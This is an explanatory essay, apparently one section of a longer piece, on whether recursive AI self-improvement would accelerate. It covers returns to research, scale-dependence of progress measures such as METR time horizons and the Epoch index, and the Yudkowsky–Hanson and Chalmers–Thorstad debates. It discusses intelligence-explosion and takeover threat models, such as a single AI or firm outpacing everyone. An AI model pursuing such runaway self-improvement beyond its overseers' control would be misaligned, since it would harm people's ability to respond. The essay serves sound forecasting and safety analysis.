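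If the effective workforce jumps only tenfold, then with a λ of 0.81 research immediately goes more than six times as fast, and nine doublings take just under a year even though r is 0.8. The accelerating case, which has no such jump, takes 17 months. The calculation leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could greatly reduce the gain. Still, progress can be far faster than today's without a self-sustaining acceleration, so the time people will have to respond depends on the size of the jump as well as r.

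### Before full automation

While people still do part of the research, doubling AI efficiency less than doubles the total research labor. If humans supply 90 units of labor and AI supplies 10, doubling AI efficiency raises the total from 100 to 110, so the feedback is weak.

If human and AI labor add together, and the human part is fixed, progress starts to accelerate by itself when AI's share of the labor passes 1/r, which is about 72% for an r of 1.39. At that r, Bostrom's crossover, where the system supplies half of the effort, would be too early. It would be right only if r were 2. If r is below 1, even a 100% share is not enough.

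All of these calculations hold r constant, but Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how many doublings are left before then. They also warn that economists have tested equations of this kind on technologies that grew by a few percent a year, whereas efficiency that doubles every 4.5 months grows more than sixfold in a year. Progress might follow the accelerating column for five or six doublings, making AI software 30 to 60 times as efficient as when it started, and then follow the slowing column.

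## Does the answer depend on how intelligence is measured?

The research equation measures software by its efficiency, which people can count in doublings. Bostrom's formula is about intelligence itself, but he gave no unit for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Benthall points this out but finds the formula useful for spelling out intuitions about self-improving systems. Without a unit, nobody can tell whether two increments of intelligence are the same size, so "each increment is harder than the last" has no definite meaning.

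Ord separates two problems here. The familiar one is that people disagree about what intelligence is. AI researchers mostly measure it by the share of answers a system gets right across many kinds of task. The AI researcher François Chollet argues instead that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On his view, if two systems have equal scores, the one that needed less data or computation is more intelligent.

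The other problem is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank systems by intelligence, the ranking would give only their order. To find out whether progress is getting harder, researchers also need to assign numbers to the gaps between systems, and there may be several reasonable ways to do this.

### One chess program, three trends

Chess ratings come from a theory in which each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player with twice the opponent's strength wins two games for every one lost. Elo ratings, the numbers chess players normally use, are the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A lead of about 120 points means odds of two to one.

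Suppose a team puts 1,000 researcher-days into a chess program every year, and its rating rises by 120 points each year. (The example ignores draws.)

| Year | Elo rating | Strength | Chance of beating the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,120 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 2,240 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 2,360 | 8 | 89% |
| 4 | 2,480 | 16 | 94% |

Progress is linear measured in Elo points, exponential in strength, and slowing in the chance of winning. Recalcitrance depends on the scale too. An extra Elo point takes about 8 researcher-days throughout. An extra unit of strength takes 1,000 researcher-days in the first year but 125 in the fourth, so the work seems to get easier. Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point takes 60 researcher-days in the first year and 191 in the fourth, so the work seems to get harder.

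Ord says that the choice of measure has caused confusion in the literature, where some papers claim that chess programs, unlike AI in other fields, improve only linearly. The same programs improve exponentially if you measure their strength.

The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate also depends on the scale, because they count progress in doublings of efficiency. In absolute units of efficiency, the pace by then would be more than 3,000 times the starting pace, because doublings would come ten times as fast and the next one would add over 300 times as much as the first did.

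### Reaching infinity on every scale

Whether growth counts as super-exponential can also change with the scale. In the table below, the measure A is each year the square of its value the year before. The other columns give its base-2 logarithm and the base-2 logarithm of that.

| Year | A | Logarithm of A | Logarithm of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
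| 3 | 256 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 | 4 |

The same history is super-exponential in the A column, exponential in the next and linear in the last.

Ord's main result about measurement is that singular growth is much harder to remove in this way. A curve whose doublings last two years, one year, six months and so on reaches infinity after four years. Its logarithm is the number of doublings, which also passes every finite number before the four years are up. Taking the logarithm again would still give a curve that reaches infinity on the same date.

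This happens because a change of scale relabels the levels of ability without moving the dates on which the system reaches them. If A grows at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

The sum is the same whatever numbers people give to the levels. So if a system reaches infinity in finite time on one scale, it also does so on any other scale that grows without bound whenever the first one does. Ord calls two such scales "similar".

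For instance, let B be the natural logarithm of A. If dA/dt = A log A, then dB/dt = B. A grows super-exponentially and B grows exponentially, but neither reaches infinity in finite time. If dA/dt = A (log A)², then dB/dt = B², and both reach infinity at the same finite time.

This result is hard to apply in practice. Ord warns that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because growth could later speed up or slow down.

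### Infinite time horizons

Some measures of the same system differ greatly, such as its accuracy and its mean time between failures, which engineers often use to rate machines. An AI system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails about once every 10 tasks. At 99% it fails once every 100 tasks, and at 99.9% once every 1,000. At 100% the average gap between failures is infinite, though the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind.

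Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the choice of coordinates.

The time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, is somewhat like a mean time between failures. The evaluation group METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human completion time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the human completion time at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, and the AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

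An infinite time horizon would mean that the AI could do these kinds of tasks perfectly at any length. Ord points out that it might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, none of which the benchmark tests. Another system might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with less compute.

METR (2026) notes a good argument that an AI with fully general human abilities would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must eventually grow super-exponentially. If this is right, super-exponential growth in the time horizon would be weak evidence that AI was speeding up its own improvement, because it could also happen as AI approached human reliability on long tasks.

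Forecasts depend heavily on the shape of this growth. In the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, one setting controls how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to METR, changing this setting can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

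The time horizon also leaves out most kinds of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire rather than for someone who already knows the project. In follow-up work, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. Doubling the time horizon also does not double the work that AI can take over. Even if the AI needs help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

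The numbers are also imprecise, especially for the best models. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts only about 230 tasks in the test set, none longer than 30 hours, and finds that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. An error that affected every model equally would not change the growth rate, but one that grows with task length could make steady progress look like acceleration.

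### Counting researchers instead of intelligence

Models of self-improvement that use algorithmic efficiency don't require a definition of intelligence, but Ord argues that they describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. In these models, the same chips run more and more researchers who are no cleverer than before.

He regards this as something of a lower bound because, at every point, the AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent, and the best plan would presumably combine the two. This is a reasonable argument, but it only compares one use of research effort with another. If the model leaves out an obstacle, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, the real process could be slower than the lower bound.

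Efficiency can also be measured in more than one way. Training efficiency determines how much compute it takes to produce a model of a given ability, and inference efficiency determines how much it takes to run one. Chan and colleagues point out that inference efficiency corresponds most directly to the number of automated researchers, but existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. Nobody knows how similar the returns are on the two measures.

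Whether progress accelerates could depend on this difference. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles training efficiency, so r for training is exactly 1. Over the same period, r for inference would be 2 if inference efficiency quadrupled, but 0.5 if it rose by only 41%. A company that uses its gains to run more copies of the same model would see progress accelerate in the first case and slow down in the second, even though training efficiency improved equally in both.

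A company could instead use better training efficiency to make a more capable model with the same compute, which would give it better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues treat this gain as extra researchers by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, and they admit that this assumption is questionable.

Their estimate that one developer could run at least two million equivalent researchers starts from OpenAI's compute, which is enough to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the calculation treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and two million is the low end after allowing for a tenfold error in either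 direction.

This headcount does not measure how good the researchers are. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, a more intelligent system could add far more to research than the headcount suggests.

Efficiency and general ability may not be similar measures in Ord's sense either. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. On tasks with no clear way to score an answer, performance might level off no matter how much compute was available. Efficiency could then go to infinity without producing a system better than people at everything.

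### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, is the closest thing to a general intelligence scale for AI. Most models have been tested on only some of these benchmarks. Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is by comparing the results of models tested on several of them. A model gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks. This lets Epoch compare models from different years, even if the newer ones have nearly perfect scores on the older benchmarks.

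Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The numbers are arbitrary and, as with Elo, have no maximum. Epoch intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this equal spacing depends on the curves Epoch fits to the benchmark scores, so it is partly a choice about how to model the data.

When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship held, a steady gain of 15 points a year on the index would mean that the time horizon grew eightfold every year. Someone might therefore conclude that AI was improving steadily or that it was taking off, depending on which measure they looked at.

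Models that excel in one narrow field also score low on the index, and developers can inflate a score by training for particular benchmarks. The index leaves out any ability that no benchmark tests, which could matter a great deal for abilities such as choosing a research direction.

### Questions that do not need a scale

If every measure has these problems, people need to choose a unit before they can answer whether each increment gets harder. They could test whether each doubling of inference efficiency takes more work than the last, for example, but they can't test whether each step in intelligence does unless they say what counts as an equal step.

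People can avoid choosing a unit by naming the start and end points. Getting from one particular chess program to another takes the same number of researcher-days whether you rate them by Elo or by strength. Likewise, people could ask how much work it takes to get from an AI that can debug an experiment to one that can plan a whole research program. The answer wouldn't tell them whether this step was bigger than the previous one, but for many practical purposes that doesn't matter.

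In the research equation, too, the choice of scale does not affect whether self-improvement accelerates. The threshold is r = 1 when A is proportional to the amount of research labor. If researchers measured software by the square of its efficiency, both r and the threshold would double, so the same systems would speed up or slow down.

Comparisons with human-only progress don't depend on the scale either. Ord imagines AI speeding up research tenfold, so that each year brings the progress people alone would have made in a decade. That would be true whether progress was measured in Elo points, index points or hours of time horizon, and he thinks it could be dangerous even if the progress curve kept its shape. But to measure such a speed-up, researchers would have to estimate how fast people would have progressed without AI.

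## What reasons are there to expect each step to stay easy or get easier?

Long before there was much AI progress to measure, people argued about how hard intelligence is to improve, using evidence from fossils, the history of technology and comparisons between human and animal minds. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the most detailed case for expecting the steps to stay easy. A mind can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and these make it more intelligent. His central question, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", is how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

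### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky introduces the question with the example of a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. k was 1.0006 in the first artificial self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reaction down.

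If each gain in intelligence led to another half as large, as in Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, k would be 0.5 and the process would die out. But unlike r, k is only a metaphor here, because nobody has defined it for AI precisely enough to measure it.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's reactor, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and k was above 1 only if you counted them. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, gains from new chip factories would come slowly, like the late neutrons, and gains from better software would come quickly, like the rest.

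Self-improvement might slow down because many problems get exponentially harder. Looking one move further ahead in chess multiplies the number of positions to check, so ten times as much computing might add only a small, fixed amount of ability. Yudkowsky agrees that some problems are like this, but says chip research is not, since growing investment kept computing power doubling. He concludes that no single law covers every field, so he looks for evidence about intelligence itself.

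### The argument from evolution

Human intelligence came from a very inefficient search. Natural selection has no foresight, and most helpful mutations disappear by chance. Even a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and when it does, the spread takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000.

Yet this search got from apes to humans without an obvious slowdown. On the dates Yudkowsky uses, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had needed ten times as much selection as the last, the second interval should have been much longer. A researcher that can plan ahead and gets better at research as it goes should therefore be able to improve quickly.

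One problem is that these are just three named points in the fossil record, and nobody knows whether the two gains in intelligence were equally large. Yudkowsky replies that brain size, tools and signs of language all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly increasing pace. He adds that if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have caught up while our ancestors struggled with the harder steps. Poison shows that pattern, since many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of all the others.

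Selection for intelligence could also have become much stronger in our ancestors, which would hide a rise in difficulty. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did, but argues that the benefit of each mutation can't have fallen very far. If the 3% advantage had fallen to 0.3%, a mutation would have had only a 0.6% chance of spreading and would have taken ten times as long to spread, so evolution would nearly have stopped.

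Yudkowsky allows one exception, which is that our ancestors may have strongly preferred clever mates. A tiny gain in intelligence could then have brought a large gain in reproductive success, so improvements could have kept spreading even as each one added less to intelligence. He thinks this leaves little room for diminishing returns, but sexual selection is common in nature, so the room may be larger than he suggests.

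A selection effect also skews the evidence, because even if intelligence almost never evolves, all observers come from planets where it did. Yudkowsky imagines a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, when each lock takes at least ten hours on average. Nearly all of them fail. Among the few who succeed, a hundred-hour lock will have taken about as long as a ten-hour one, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time. The time a step took on Earth may therefore be weak evidence of how hard it was.

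However, very hard steps should then be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. The time between *Australopithecus* and humans is probably too short to contain one. If evolution did get past a hidden barrier, it probably did so before any animal was as intelligent as a mouse.

### Why bigger brains suggest rising returns

Yudkowsky's argument about brain size starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system, for example. Over time, selection should balance the two, so that a little more energy would give roughly the same reproductive benefit whether it went to the brain or the immune system.

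Suppose a mutation then lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and save the energy. Similarly, if your rooms are already bright enough, more efficient bulbs will lower your electricity bill. But if you want much more light, you may buy so many of the new bulbs that your bill goes up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

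Over the course of evolution, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better brain algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. If AI works the same way, better software and more hardware would each make the other more valuable.

The evidence doesn't show how large these returns were. It also combines two effects: how much a larger brain adds to intelligence, and how much intelligence adds to reproductive success. Very intelligent people don't always have many children. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom many people considered the cleverest person of his time, had only one. Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and Yudkowsky accepts that at least one of the two returns may have fallen in recent evolutionary history.

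### Gains that happen only once

Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from language, which lets people build on what others have learned. If so, the single step of acquiring language made individual humans look far more impressive than they are, and a machine could not gain as much by repeating it.

Yudkowsky answers that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. The question is whether more such steps remain, and he doubts that a species as young as ours has already taken all the big ones. People cannot, for example, copy a skill directly from one brain to another, rewrite their own mental algorithms or add more brain tissue.

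But Yudkowsky acknowledges that going from no shared knowledge to a little might help more than going from a little to perfect sharing. The printing press is some evidence against this, because it brought large gains long after people had speech and writing, though we can't infer from it how much perfect copying would add.

### From evolution to engineering

Yudkowsky expects the steps that were easy for evolution to be easy for engineers too, since engineers can plan a whole design in advance. Freely rotating wheels, for instance, are simple for engineers but have hardly ever evolved. He calls human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence". If people took 80 years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*.

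This assumes that engineers would build the abilities humans share with other animals before adding the distinctively human ones. But language models could write essays and computer code while robots were still far clumsier than mice. Yudkowsky had considered a similar possibility, writing that if the step to *Homo sapiens* proved that slow, he would conclude that people had matched the abilities of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one. In that case, the fossil record would be little guide to how hard the next step was. The evolutionary argument therefore gives more support to the claim that no barrier stands just above human intelligence than to the claim that today's AI systems will be easy to improve.

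### Researchers whose brains never improved

People have made every scientific discovery so far with brains of essentially the same design. Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed computing power rising at the same rate even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Faster engineers should improve computers faster. If computing speed doubles every 18 months and the engineers run on those computers, the next doubling should take 9 months, then 4.5, and so on.

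Yudkowsky does not believe these numbers, but he thinks their direction is right. A mind running a million times as fast as ours could do all the thinking between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. He expects better mental algorithms to matter even more than speed, and extra copies to matter least, because no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist.

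The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Discoveries may be getting harder, but scientists have never been able to use them to redesign their own brains. The history of science therefore shows how researchers of fixed ability cope with harder problems, and researchers who could improve themselves might do much better. But this is a point about optimization power rather than recalcitrance, so it gives no reason to think that the problems themselves will stay easy.

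### Chalmers's premise

Chalmers argues from a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, if people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, it is also at least 10% better at designing such systems, so it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 rounds, intelligence has increased more than a hundredfold. Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for enough rounds to reach superintelligence, and only for some kinds of AI.

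The thesis allows recalcitrance to rise in percentage terms. When a machine is twice as intelligent, its next 10% gain can take twice as much work, because the machine is also twice as good at the work. This is the borderline case where r is 1. The thesis doesn't cover how long each round takes, and Chalmers gets the speed from a separate assumption that these machines would run on much faster hardware than brains.

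He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He is optimistic mainly because small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Turing helped to create the computer, whereas an average person would have created nothing comparable. But Turing did not design a mind more intelligent than his own, and he built on the work of many other people. The example shows that talent matters a great deal, but the thesis requires more than that. Thorstad rejects the thesis because he expects good ideas to become harder to find.

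The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink exponentially and approach a limit. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers pointed out that his argument defines each new machine as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so the gains can't shrink in this way. This answers the objection as McDermott stated it but leaves open whether anyone could build the next machine. Chalmers agreed that much depended on the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

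He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. If we could train a "superteacher" who was better than any existing teacher at teaching, including teaching teachers, there should be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, partly because pupils' brains limit what even the best teacher can achieve. The cases differ because an AI designer could change the brain itself. But the parody shows that the form of the argument is not enough without a reason to think that the thesis holds in the field in question.

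### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and again live in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Hanson expected AI to develop more like earlier technologies. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine and then to railroads, with many people contributing along the way.

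Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which secretly improves the tools it uses to improve its tools, until it can take over most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking, including tools for building more tools. By 1968, his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that even a brilliant idea needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

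Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. A better text editor saves a programmer some time, but it doesn't give them a better brain. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that a small AI project could find thousands of small insights by itself.

Hanson argued that with brain emulations, the world economy might double every year or even every month. He thought the whole economy would accelerate together, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to leave everyone else behind. They disagreed more about this than about whether each step would get harder.

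Whether each step stays easy depends partly on how easily improvements spread. Yudkowsky notes that China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could import knowledge that richer countries had produced. Chimpanzees could not import the genes that improved human brains, so they never caught up.

The two men therefore looked for different evidence. Yudkowsky would see support for his view if a simple design produced a large jump in ability, or if one laboratory got far ahead. Hanson looked for progress from accumulated knowledge, cheaper hardware and many modest improvements that competitors could copy.

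In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the best Go player in the world by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as support for his side of the debate with Hanson, because the program was simple, improved very quickly and came from a single laboratory. Hanson had responded to earlier progress in Go in *How Different AGI Software*. He agreed that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference, but said that this is rare and that most of the value comes from many small innovations. Go is also a poor test of their dispute, because it has fixed rules and a program can play itself millions of times to see what works.

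### What language models add to the debate

Language models are a better test because they are useful for many kinds of work. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, compares the two men's predictions with what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising approach? | No | Yes | Language models far surpassed it without using it |
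| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| Can AI projects easily use one another's improvements? | No, their designs differ too much | Yes, their designs will converge | Most adopted the same design, the transformer |
| What matters most for progress? | Better algorithms | Hardware and accumulated knowledge | Compute grew enormously, and algorithms improved too |

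The review concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall, but several commenters disagree. One points out that developers mostly train new models from scratch rather than reuse parts of old ones, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Another replies that people do transfer abilities between models, for example by training a small model on a larger one's answers.

People also disagree about whether progress in AI came from large or small ideas. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 is better than GPT-3 because of many small improvements. A commenter responds that the idea behind the transformer was very simple, and that most of the difference between the two models came from extra compute and the engineering needed to use it.

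Yudkowsky has since written that reality differed from Hanson's view even more than his own predictions did, because such simple designs could produce such general abilities. But he was surprised that so much progress came from adding compute, without any AI improving itself.

The amount of compute is the part of this history that matters most for recalcitrance. Yudkowsky had argued from the fourfold growth in brain size that greater intelligence does not require exponentially more hardware. He had also guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind as intelligent as a human. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the compute used in machine learning runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, a total increase of about 65,000-fold.

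Yudkowsky thinks that cleverer researchers would have needed much less compute. If he is right, a more intelligent AI might find algorithms that human researchers missed, and recalcitrance would then fall. But the history doesn't show that such algorithms exist, and so far the people who improved AI the most have also used far more hardware.

Even if progress comes from many small innovations, as Hanson expects, the steps need not be hard. Thousands of automated researchers might be very good at finding such innovations, provided that testing them took few resources. Progress would then be smoother than Yudkowsky expected, and competitors would find it easier to keep up, but progress could still be very fast.

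## What reasons are there to expect each step to get harder?

Even if early steps are easy, later ones may not be. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that AI may come close to human intelligence but doubts that its growth would then keep accelerating until machines were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim that deserves a low probability without strong evidence, which he thinks its supporters haven't produced.

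Sustained acceleration would be extraordinary by historical standards, because very few things have ever grown at an accelerating rate for so long. It would be less surprising if AI could do all of the research, because the equation economists use for ordinary technologies then produces accelerating growth whenever r is above 1. Supporters therefore need evidence that AI can take over the research and that r would stay above 1 for many doublings.

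### Fishing in a pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in the shallows, and the rest take longer and longer. In the 1950s, American drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they won approval for fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

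Stricter rules for drug trials may explain some of the first decline, but the pattern is common enough that AI research would be a surprising exception. The pattern is weaker evidence against acceleration, because a new drug does not help discover the next one. These figures are evidence that β is above 0 in the research equation, but progress can still accelerate as long as β is below λ. Ord adds that in standard growth models, diminishing returns alone can never stop progress.

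Forethought calculated how fast technology in general might advance, allowing for diminishing returns. If the effective number of researchers grew fivefold a year for a decade, starting when AI does as much research as people do, technology would reach about 50 times its starting level. That much progress would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. The calculation assumes that the extra researchers don't get in one another's way too much. Forethought concedes that if ten million times as much research effort raised annual growth only from 1.5% to 19.6%, the case for a tenfold speed-up would no longer be clear.

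Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves explained why research gets harder with what they called the complexity brake (quoted in Walsh 2016, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*). The more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow research on how minds work.

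How much the need to learn a field slows progress depends partly on who is learning. Each human scientist has to spend years studying a field from scratch and can master only a small part of it. Thorstad concedes that AI is very good at handling large amounts of knowledge, but he still expects the easy discoveries to run out. AI has also made a lot of progress without a theory of cognition. Engineers built language models that write essays and code, even though they still understand only part of how these models work.

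### Gains that keep shrinking

Walsh, a computer scientist, expected AI to become superhuman within 30 or 40 years, but he did not expect a runaway increase in its intelligence. He points out that a system could improve itself forever and still never exceed a fixed level. If each gain is half the last, he writes, its intelligence will never more than double.

That figure assumes that the first gain is half of the starting level, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on approaches 2. If the first gain were 100%, the limit would be three times the starting level, and if it were 10%, the limit would be 1.2 times. (Chalmers got 21% rather than 20% because his gains compound.)

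In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies to Walsh that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose sum eventually passes any number you choose. Yampolskiy had made much the same arguments as Walsh a year before him, so the reply is partly to his own earlier work.

| Rounds of improvement | Level if each gain is half the last | Level if the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... |
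|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 3.0 |
| 100 | Just under 2 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | Just under 2 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | Just under 2 | 14.4 |

Yampolskiy is right that diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling, but his series grows too slowly to offer much support for an explosion. If every round took a month, the system would need more than 1,000 years to reach ten times its starting level.

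The rounds could also get shorter. If each took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into two months, and the system would pass every level of intelligence in that time. However, the fiftieth round would have to take about five billionths of a second, and by then the system would be only 4.5 times as intelligent as when it started.

The result is different again if each fraction is a percentage gain over the system's current level. A system that improves by 100%, then 50%, then 33% reaches two, three and then four times its starting level, so it grows linearly with each step. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink and what they are fractions of, and neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy had data on this.

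### Being intelligent and designing intelligence

Walsh also thinks that people confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. He wrote in 2016 that machine learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but that people, not the speech systems, had improved machine learning. People find it much easier to learn a new task than to become better learners, and IQ scores rose only slowly over the last century.

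The speech example is now out of date, because AI systems already do part of the research at Anthropic. Research ability can evidently come with general ability, but we can't infer from this whether the two rise in proportion.

Chalmers's thesis requires increases in intelligence to bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad thinks his main evidence, the difference between Turing and an average person, is poor. The example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing's design ability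 may have been far above average rather than slightly above it.

This leaves the thesis unsupported but not refuted. Better evidence would need to cover many rounds of improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research agenda for self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration, because a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. Yampolskiy thinks this group of objections is probably the strongest. A superintelligent system would by definition be better than people at AI research, so it would make any improvement that was possible, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible.

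Thorstad has a similar complaint about Bostrom's scenarios. He finds faster hardware, larger libraries and better brain emulations plausible, but sees no reason to think they would sustain rapid growth for long. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". He thinks the scenario in which programmers lack one key insight merely restates the hope of an intelligence explosion. These are good objections to sustained growth, but weaker ones to Bostrom's claim that progress could be easy for a stretch around human level, because no single person has read the whole library, and a mind that had might be much more capable.

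### More computing for the same gain

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each field, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance.

The chess and Go results are in Elo points, so they would look exponential if measured as playing strength. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest other measures on which performance grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is one such measure, though it has the same problems of scale as any other.

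In a related argument, Walsh says a dog would not learn chess just because its brain ran faster. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried this, and that a dog with thousands of years to practice might play a decent game. He compares the dog to the Intel 286, an early computer chip that was too slow for live speech recognition, which faster chips can do. He admits this is speculation. The dog is also not a close comparison, because an automated researcher would already be able to do research. The relevant question is how much progress would come from adding more such researchers or making them faster.

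*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) replies to Thorstad and other skeptics. It distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also models how automated research could accelerate, assuming that the number of AI researchers is proportional to effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency).

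A critic objected online that copies of one system are not like extra colleagues because they would all have the same blind spots, and that five copies of a chatbot would not produce ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an imaginary researcher called Ava could work on separate problems and learn different things, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a couple of Avas would be useful but expected diminishing returns after that. If the critic is right, λ is lower for AI researchers than you would expect from their numbers, and progress might not accelerate even if ideas got harder to find only slowly.

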